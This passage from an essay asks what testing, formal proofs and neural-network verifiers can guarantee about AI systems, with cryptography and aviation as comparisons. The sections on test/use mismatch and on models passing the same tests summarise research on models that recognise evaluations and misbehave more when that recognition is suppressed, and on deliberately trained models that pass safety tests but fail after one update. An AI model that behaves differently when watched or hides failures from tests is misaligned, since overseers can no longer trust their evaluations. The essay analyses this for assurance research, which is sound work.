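SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys, and its designers hoped it would withstand quantum computers. It developed from a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo, and in early July 2022 NIST selected it for a further round of study. By the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had broken it. They recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core.

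Each party's secret in SIKE is a route from one elliptic curve (a kind of equation that cryptographers use) to another. Each party also has to publish where its route takes certain points, so that the two parties' calculations agree. Some researchers had worried about these extra points, but nobody had exploited them against SIKE itself until Castryck and Decru did so with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, long before anyone proposed the scheme.

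The reduction behind SIKE remained valid. Breaking the scheme still meant solving the underlying problem, but that problem turned out to be easy. Eleven years of public study had given little sign of how close the scheme was to failure, whereas a bridge might bend measurably before it fails.

### The cryptographic findings of 2026

"Breaking encryption" can mean several things. It can mean running a known attack on more or better hardware, finding a new attack that takes fewer steps, or showing that a mathematical assumption behind a security argument is false, whether or not anyone can exploit that in practice. The last two both happened with SIKE, but they don't always occur together.

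The factoring records of September 2026 were larger computations. RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, fails if someone can factor its public number. On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored one with 862 bits, breaking a record from 2020. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the earlier record, says in Hall's *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that experts expected the new number to take about three times as much computation as the old one. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude and posted its factors in *RSA-896* (2026), where anyone can check them by multiplying. Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or about 1,100 GPUs running continuously.

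The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates by extrapolation that factoring a 2048-bit number, the usual size today, would be about 35 billion times harder with the same method. That comes to roughly a trillion GPU-years. Such an estimate holds only until someone finds a better method. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, AI agents working with cryptographers found two cheaper ways to attack older 1024-bit keys, though 2048-bit keys remain secure.

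HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard, had survived two years of expert review before Anthropic's model found, in about 60 hours, a symmetry that its designers hadn't known an attacker could use. The resulting attack reduces the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they are much weaker than the designers intended.

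In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Theorists had based many results on it. But Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

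An assumption closer to practice weakened in November. NIST's new quantum-resistant standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm whose number of operations grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible as one component of these lattices gets larger. The standards keep that component at a fixed size. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, explains that the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions, and older attacks take less computation. The group still expects the algorithm to improve and recommends that users combine schemes based on different mathematics.

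On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They attribute the weaknesses to the underlying mathematics, not to programming errors or simply more computing power. They also say that the public faces no immediate threat and that NIST's quantum-resistant standards are unaffected. Outsiders can't yet tell how serious the attacks are, because the companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the NIST standards by the first half of 2027.

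A cipher's survival under attack is evidence only about the attackers it has faced. Much of the confidence in today's ciphers comes from decades of failed attacks by people, but HAWK's two years of review turned out to be a poor guide to what an AI model would find. The evidence can also favor a cipher. Anthropic found no improvement in non-quantum attacks on the main lattice systems, and CIRG would like laboratories to report such negative results routinely, along with what they tried and how hard they tried.

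Checking a claimed attack can be difficult. The attack on HAWK comes with code that anyone can run, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES speed-up was right. Computer-checked proofs can help in such cases, but Matthew Green warns in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that human experts often still have to check whether the theorem means what people think it means.

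### seL4 and CompCert

An operating system's kernel controls which programs can use which memory and devices, so a fault there can compromise everything else. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that the 8,700 lines of C code in a small kernel called seL4 do only what its specification allows. This rules out crashes and the buffer overflows that attackers often exploit, among other faults.

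The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for every line of C, and took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Testing and use had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof effort found another 144. These figures for size and effort date from before AI systems could write such proofs.

In 2009 Klein's team had to assume the correctness of the hardware, the start-up code, some hand-written low-level code and the compiler, which translates a program into the instructions a processor runs. A later proof removed the need to trust the compiler on one type of processor. Another proof showed that seL4 can keep one program's information from reaching another, but its mathematical model left out how long operations take. In 2014 David Cock and colleagues measured information leaking through these differences in timing. In a trial for the US defence research agency DARPA,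 professional hackers who controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not get past seL4 to the flight controls.

CompCert is a compiler for the C language. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that if the original program has a well-defined meaning, the translated program behaves as that meaning allows. By 2009 the work ran to 42,000 lines and had taken about three person-years. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah then tested CompCert on randomly generated programs for about six years of processor time. They had found hundreds of bugs in other compilers, including many in the middle stages that rearrange a program to make it faster. They found no wrong translations in CompCert's middle stages, which had been proved correct.

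They did find errors in the part of CompCert that first reads the program, which the proof didn't cover at the time. Another error came from the mathematical description of the PowerPC processor that the proof relied on. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction could hold nothing below −32,768, a limit the description had omitted. Ariane 5 was lost to a number too large for the same 16-bit format, but in this case the next program in the chain rejected the faulty instruction.

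### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer had predicted this kind of trouble in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can show how a program behaves on an abstract machine, which always behaves as defined. A physical computer can overheat or contain a manufacturing fault, and only observation can show that it matches the definition. So Fetzer concluded that nobody can prove what a program will do when it runs on a physical computer.

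Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal in protest. They thought Fetzer had misrepresented their field, since nobody in it believed that mathematics could guarantee the behaviour of physical objects. The logician Jon Barwise added that the same gap between a model and the world exists wherever people apply mathematics. An engineer's calculation about a girder, for example, is also about a model.

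Fetzer was right about the logic, and not everyone selling proved systems was careful about it. In 1991 a British company sued the Ministry of Defence over claims that the ministry's Viper microprocessor had a proven design, but the company went out of business before a court could decide. Proofs are still useful despite Fetzer's objection. When Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three proved distributed systems in 2017, they found 16 bugs and traced them to assumptions behind the proofs, mostly where proved code met unproved code. The testers of CompCert had a similar experience. With a proof, people can test a list of assumptions instead of every line of the program, provided that someone has written the list and included everything important.

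This supports the sceptic's first premise less than it might seem to. Checking the S-box bound or the seL4 proof requires the exact object and an exact claim, but not the designers' reasons. Moonshot's published weights are an equally exact object, although whether proofs can handle so many numbers is a separate question. An exact claim is harder to supply for a language model. An attacker who recovers an AES key with much less work than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys has broken the cipher, and Daemen and Rijmen would have to agree. If a language model helps a user write a cruel but legal letter, its developers and critics may disagree about whether it has failed.

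## Could enough testing replace knowledge of how a system works?

Testing can establish an upper limit on a system's failure rate even if nobody knows how the system works. Suppose someone draws prompts at random from those that users will send, runs a model on each one and counts the bad answers. They can then calculate this limit, whether the answers come from a trained network, a hand-written program or a clerk. The limit is a guarantee, since it bounds the probability of failure under stated assumptions. So the sceptic's first premise looks false as it stands. The remaining difficulties are how low a limit testing can practically demonstrate and whether the assumptions are true of a language model.

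### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Many values of *p* could produce a clean record, so statisticians ask how large *p* could be before a clean record became surprising, meaning that it would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

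Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, *n* trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the system's failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. For 300 trials, that limit is 1 in 100. If the true rate were higher, at least 95 out of 100 such test campaigns would produce a failure. One failure in the 300 trials raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 63.

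The target for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems is one per billion flight hours, a figure that regulators first worked out for Concorde. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets it. That is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft.

### Two papers from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, 10,000 copies tested at once would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Butler and Finelli looked for a way to avoid such long tests and found none.

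Fixing bugs as they turn up doesn't shorten testing enough. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much confidence an observer can gain in a program by watching it run without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion would require a billion hours of observation. An observer can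 reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable.

Littlewood and Strigini then asked what could justify such a strong starting belief. A development method's perfect record is too little evidence. If the method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, the same kind of analysis gives only an 11/12 probability that the eleventh will be sufficiently reliable. Separate teams could each write a version of the program and let the versions vote, but some inputs are hard for every team, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another. Proofs are open to Fetzer's objection about the gap between a model and the world. Littlewood and Strigini thought combining all this evidence would help, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

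These arguments concerned programs that people had written line by line. Having the source code didn't let engineers demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, and regulators certified flight software largely on the quality of the process that produced it, which Littlewood and Strigini considered inadequate. Designed software never had strong statistical assurance at the highest reliability levels, so the lack of such assurance there doesn't distinguish trained networks from it.

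In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their earlier message but denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. Cheap computers had made far longer simulated tests possible. With more tests, the main doubts become whether the simulation is faithful and whether one can trust the "oracle", the procedure that decides if an answer is right.

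A laboratory can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, so it can realistically test three million prompts, but people can't read three million answers. The judge will usually be another model. Suppose it misses a share *m* of the bad answers, at random. If it finds no failures in *n* prompts, that result limits *p* × (1 − *m*) rather than the failure rate *p* itself, so the limit on *p* becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *m*)). Missing half the failures only doubles the limit, which is tolerable. But if the judge always misses one kind of failure, such as a well-hidden flaw in a piece of code, no number of prompts puts any limit on how often that kind occurs.

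### Medicines and driverless cars

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century because controlled trials show that it works, though pharmacologists still disagree about how it steadies mood. Randomly assigning patients to the drug or a placebo balances the two groups, on average, even for causes of illness that nobody has thought of, so researchers can test whether the drug works without knowing how.

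Testing can rule out failures only down to a certain rarity. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the rule of three puts the risk below 1 in 1,000. A reaction that affects one patient in 20,000 will probably first appear after approval, so regulators keep collecting reports once a drug is on sale. Knowing how a drug works doesn't replace testing. Merck designed the painkiller Vioxx to block one enzyme, and some pharmacologists suspected from its mechanism that it might promote clots. But Merck withdrew it only in 2004, after millions of people had taken it, when a trial found 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events on the drug, against 26 on placebo.

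Driverless cars are a closer comparison, since they rely on trained networks to perceive the road and other traffic. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had been in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 per cent less frequent than with human drivers.

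The comparison depends on how Waymo calculates the figure for human drivers. Waymo uses police records from the counties where its cars operate, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the roughly one in three injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It cannot adjust for the time of day, and none of its main cities gets much snow. The human drivers include drunk and exhausted ones, so the figures don't measure the cars against a sober, attentive driver.

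The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own count in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It excluded incidents that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported and found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher. This independent count supports the broad result, but IIHS warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other companies don't publish their mileage.

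This is good evidence, and collecting it didn't require knowing what the networks' parameters mean. But it is far weaker than aviation standards require. At a guessed average of 15 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles takes about 18 million hours. Even without a single serious crash, the rule of three would show only that such crashes happen less than once in 6 million hours, a limit more than 150 times higher than one in a billion. Waymo doesn't need evidence that strong because it has to beat human drivers, who crash often enough for a taxi fleet to measure the difference.

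### Safety cases and aircraft with trained parts

A company keeps changing its software during the years it takes to accumulate a crash record, so the record can't settle whether next month's version is fit to release. Waymo says it uses crash data to check past decisions and supports the decision to release with a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

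For a language model that answers questions about prescriptions, the top claim of a safety case might be that the model gives a dangerous dose less than once in 100,000 answers. Getting through 300,000 test questions without a dangerous answer supports that claim only if the questions resemble what patients ask, the judge recognises dangerous doses, and the model on sale is the one that was tested. The safety case sets out each of these conditions as a claim that needs its own evidence. It may also include protections outside the model, such as a pharmacist who checks every dose. This structure helps critics see which claims to challenge, but it adds no evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's complaint about engineers who combine different kinds of evidence informally also applies to a badly argued safety case.

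Aviation regulators are working out what to require of trained parts, and so far they are keeping those parts out of the most dangerous jobs. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been drafting a standard since 2019. In a 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the committee explained that the existing rules don't fit because engineers normally trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which they can't do with a design learned by a machine.

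The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed once in service. It will also stop at assurance level C, which aviation normally uses for parts whose failure would be "major" rather than hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA's limit for major failures is about one in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a part meets this limit takes 300,000 hours of testing without such a failure, which a thousand simulators could run in under two weeks. The committee has therefore limited trained parts to roughly the levels where testing can provide substantial evidence.

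The committee had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. It also lists a paper on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), due in June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing regulations in parallel. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

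In a conference paper that month, EASA (2026) listed the evidence it expects from developers. They should define the system's operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, show that the model works on new data and under disturbances, and watch for declining performance in service. EASA also published a draft guidance paper in June that extends its approach to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present. None of this requires developers to explain the network's parameters. But the approach depends on describing the conditions of use in advance, which is feasible for a runway detector and much less so for a chatbot.

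### When the test isn't like the use

The rule of three applies only if the trials are a fair sample of later use. Patients in a drug trial have much the same biology as later patients, and the streets where self-driving cars are tested in Phoenix change slowly. But people use language models for whatever they like, and the uses change as the models improve. Some users also look for failures. A prompt that defeats the safeguards might turn up once in ten million ordinary conversations, but someone who finds it can send it repeatedly and post it online, so the failure rate depends on the users as much as the model.

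Distribution shift of this sort affects every product to some degree. A more unusual problem arises when a system can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test any number of times would have given the same false result, which researchers exposed by measuring emissions on the road.

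Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found patterns in the model's activations that had grown stronger during alignment training, some of them associated with fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model said less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them, although suppressing activations could also disturb a model in other ways.

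Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined the activations of several open-weight models for signs that they recognized a test, using scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave. Most of the models almost never said they were being tested. Their internal recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked, and it disappeared when the researchers removed instructions about the model's own thinking. Test designers can use these findings to try to make tests harder to recognize.

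It is unsettled how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Researchers added or deleted remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of eight open-weight models and saw only small changes in the answers. But that experiment covers only recognition that a model puts into words. If a model recognises tests without saying so, a clean record might limit the failure rate only on inputs that the model takes for tests, and the tester has no formula for estimating the failure rate in ordinary use from that.

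### Two models that pass the same tests

Even a perfect test of a model may reveal little about how it will behave after further training, and developers and customers keep training models after release. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) calls a model aligned if it never gives an answer from a list of forbidden ones, and robustly aligned if that remains true after one step of gradient descent, of any size, on a given set of data. The paper proves that no black-box test, meaning one that uses only the model's inputs and outputs, can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries.

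A taxi model is enough to show the reason. Let the fare be *w*₂ × *w*₁ × distance, with no fixed charge. One version has *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 3, and another has *w*₁ = 0.1 and *w*₂ = 30. Both charge €3 per kilometre, so no ride of any length can tell them apart. Now train each of them for one step on a single ride, 1 kilometre for €4, with a step size of 0.01. Each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter, so the lopsided version moves much further:

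| | Before: *w*₁, *w*₂ | Fare per km | After: *w*₁, *w*₂ | Fare per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1, 3 | €3 | 1.06, 3.02 | €3.20 |
| Version B | 0.1, 30 | €3 | 0.7, 30.002 | €21.00 |

The proof does the same thing with matrices, multiplying one layer by a matrix and the next by the matrix's inverse. This leaves every output unchanged but alters the gradients. A large network allows so many choices of matrix that someone can choose one that makes a particular forbidden answer appear after the update. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers hidden this way can grow in proportion to the number of spare parameters.

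Bakman and colleagues also trained language models to pass standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to jailbreaks, but to fail them after one training step on harmless data.

The theorem rules out a certificate, based on a model's answers alone, that covers versions nobody has tested yet. It proves that any well-behaved model has a treacherous twin, under what the paper calls mild conditions, but it doesn't show that ordinary training is likely to produce one, and the experimenters had to train for the effect deliberately. The twin in the proof is also a simple kind of network that copies the original's behaviour, and it need not share a language model's architecture. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that nobody updates, and a developer who does update one can test the new version before releasing it. It also doesn't apply to a tester who can read the parameters, who could tell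 the two taxi models apart by comparing 0.1 and 30 with 1 and 3.

### Where testing is enough

Suppose an AI agent cheats on 1 in 100 of its tasks. If we treat a task as a flight hour, that rate is 10 million times the aviation limit for catastrophes, although the comparison is crude because cheating on a task is rarely a catastrophe. Testing can easily show that such an agent is unreliable, since 300 tasks drawn at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it cheating at least once. Testing becomes inadequate only as agents get much better.

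Defenders of testing argue that society accepts lithium treatment and robotaxis on statistical evidence, so it would be odd to demand a full explanation of a language model that drafts letters. This seems right where occasional errors are acceptable. For example, an insurer that wants to sort claims with a fixed model can test it on 30,000 letters drawn at random from last year's post and have people check the results. If they find no errors, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 for as long as the letters stay similar, and it can keep sampling new letters to check whether they have changed.

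Test results are also usable for medical treatments and driverless taxis because their failures are separate and limited in scale. One patient's bad reaction doesn't cause the next patient's, a taxi crash harms a few people at most, and regulators can withdraw either product before many people are harmed. Copies of one language model share every flaw, so a single trigger could make them all fail in the same way at once. And for the systems that most worry Yudkowsky and Soares, nobody can randomly sample the situations in which a system first has the means to do irreversible harm.

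## What can be proved about a trained neural network today?

The proof about taxi fares covered every distance from zero upwards, while a test covers only the distances tried. Larger networks also do known arithmetic on known numbers, and programs called verifiers look for proofs about them.

The properties all require the output to satisfy a stated condition for every input in a stated region. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, verifiers look for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. Finding one disproves the property, and showing that none exists proves it. A verifier may also run out of time before it does either.

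The most widely studied property is local robustness. A network is locally robust around a particular photograph if it gives the photograph's correct label to every image that differs from the photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel.

### Bounding a network by hand

Many networks alternate between weighted sums and rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Suppose a drone uses two ReLUs to decide how hard to steer against sideways drift. The input *x* is the drift in metres, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). One unit computes ReLU(*x*), which is positive only when the drone drifts right, and the other computes ReLU(−*x*), which is positive only when it drifts left. The steering effort is their sum, and the manufacturer wants a proof that it never exceeds 1.5.

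Interval bound propagation calculates the range of values each layer can produce, one layer at a time, starting from the range of inputs. To find the smallest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. For the largest value it does the reverse. Here *x* runs from −1 to 1, and so does −*x*. Each ReLU's output therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the effort lies between 0 and 2, which is not enough to prove the property.

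The effort never actually exceeds 1, because the drone can't drift left and right at once. Interval bound propagation keeps a separate range for each unit and ignores that both depend on the same *x*, so it allows for both units reaching their maximum together. The method is sound, meaning it never proves a false property, but incomplete, meaning it fails to prove some true ones.

Splitting the problem into cases brings back the lost information:

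| | Drift | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(−*x*) | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Drifting right | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Drifting left | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Every possible drift falls under one of the two cases, and the effort is at most 1 in both, so the property holds.

A method called CROWN gets the same answer without splitting. When a ReLU's input *z* is between −1 and 1, its output is never above the line (*z* + 1)/2. The effort is therefore at most (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2, where *x* cancels out and leaves 1. Using lines rather than ranges matters more in deeper networks, because each layer widens ranges that were already too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with interval bounds, which moved the final bounds by about 6 at most in a four-layer network from a verification competition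 and by almost 800 in a six-layer network.

### Why exact checking is hard

Linear bounds are also inexact, so a complete verifier must also split the problem into cases. Once it has fixed every ReLU as either "on" (passing its input through) or "off" (giving zero), the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. There are finitely many cases, so the search always ends, whereas some questions about arbitrary programs are undecidable. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 ReLUs can give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

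In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every ReLU network would disprove the conjecture P≠NP. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each variable in a puzzle is 0 or 1, and a rule might require that *a* is 1, *b* is 1, or *c* is 0. The unit ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 if that rule is broken and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each rule, the network's first output counts the broken rules. Because a network's inputs can also be fractions, a second output adds up *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for every variable *x*. This expression is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Both outputs can therefore be zero together only if the puzzle has a solution, so deciding whether they can is as hard as deciding whether the puzzle is solvable.

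This result concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest that includes 100 networks made from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Four verifiers solved all 100.

### ACAS Xu

Katz's team tried their verifier, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier version of the system looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers had trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advice, which is "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

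Reluplex proved that dozens of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching fast, as required. Another property requires a network to either repeat its advice or output "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and the system has just advised a weak left turn. Reluplex found an input for which one network did neither.

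Some of the original checks took days, and a few never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. A counterexample shows that a network breaks a stated rule. Neither result shows whether two aircraft would collide, since that also depends on how they fly after the advice.

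The proofs did not require anyone to find out what any of the 300 units was for, which is direct evidence against the sceptic's first premise, that strong assurance rests on knowing why a system works. The engineers did need rules worth proving, and they could write them because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds.

### The state of the art in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams, and 13 verifiers took part in 2026. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which had also won every year from 2021 to 2024. It bounds ReLUs with lines, adjusts the slopes of those lines to make the bounds as tight as it can (the α in its name), and splits cases when that isn't enough (the β). A graphics processor lets it bound thousands of cases at once. It settled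 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition, including these:

| Networks | Parameters, at most | Property | Proved | Counter-example | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice follows a rule in stated encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 4,000 | A system in a safe state stays safe | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence keep its label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
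| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changing some or all pixels slightly keeps the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 keeps the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The safety certificates come closest here to a guarantee about a whole system. Each network includes a model of how the system moves, and the proof covers every state within stated limits rather than only those near one example. This is feasible because each state consists of only two to six numbers.

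The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of the properties to be proved about it allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, multiply activations by one another, and straight lines fit such products less well. The people who set the transformer test had also removed the images that a simple method could verify. Another verifier, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer checks, but a faulty verifier could have given the same answers without anyone noticing, because the setters had also removed images with easily found counterexamples.

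Verifiers do contain errors. Ladner and colleagues rejected 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one from α,β-CROWN, because they were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They rejected none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that nobody would have to trust the verifier.

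Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One of the best such networks correctly labels 84 per cent of a standard set of small photographs, while ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent. For 66 per cent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's label is correct and stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. When the allowed change is 8/255, the best networks in the competition have a proved accuracy of only about 35 per cent.

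### Randomised smoothing

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a way to get a certificate without examining the network's parameters. They add random noise to many copies of an image, run the network on each copy and return the label with the most votes. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, called randomised smoothing, not to the network alone.

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Suppose that the winning label gets a share *p* of the votes, where *p* is more than half. Then no change to the original image smaller than

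*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the winner. As in the reliability index for girders, Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the winning label from those that don't, and the change moves the cloud straight towards it. If a share *p* of the cloud is on the winning side, the cloud's centre is σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) from the boundary, and the label keeps its majority as long as the change is smaller than that distance.

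Researchers have to estimate *p* from samples. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that *p* is at least 0.9997. With σ = 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, *R* is then 0.5 × 3.43, or about 1.7. Using 100,000 copies raises *R* only to about 2.0. An attacker who concentrated a change of size 1.7 on a few pixels could make them unrecognisable, but the same change spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical test image would alter each by only about 0.004, or one step on the usual 255-step scale.

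The method works for any network that people can run enough times. Cohen and colleagues used it on a network with about 25 million parameters that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, and certified correct labels for 49 per cent of the photographs against changes of size up to 0.5. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, each image requires thousands of runs, and accuracy falls because the noise makes the images harder to classify.

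### Certificates for language models

Work on language models has produced several certificates, each covering much less than the model's full behaviour. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, predicts the same next word under any small change to the numbers that represent the words of a prompt. At a radius of 0.002, generally far too small to turn one word into another, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. It widens its calculated bounds by a factor of two because a smaller factor had produced some false certificates. No theorem shows that two is enough, so these certificates are not strictly proofs.

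Researchers often study a language model by training a more readable network to imitate one of its layers. For GPT-2, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves a limit on how far the imitation can depart from the real layer over a region of similar inputs. The verifier can't yet follow a region of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff build a separate region at each layer from examples of reworded sentences. These regions are still too small to join up into a proof about the whole model.

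A trained network may not have much local robustness to prove, even with a perfect verifier. Ladner and Althoff report that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases. It is also unclear whether the prediction should always stay the same, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study small models that read a text word by word and keep a memory of fixed size. Their method can certify that the label such a model gives a document stays the same however many times an altered passage appears before it. Covering such inputs is useful because attackers use long prompts to weaken chatbots' safeguards, but these models only classify documents.

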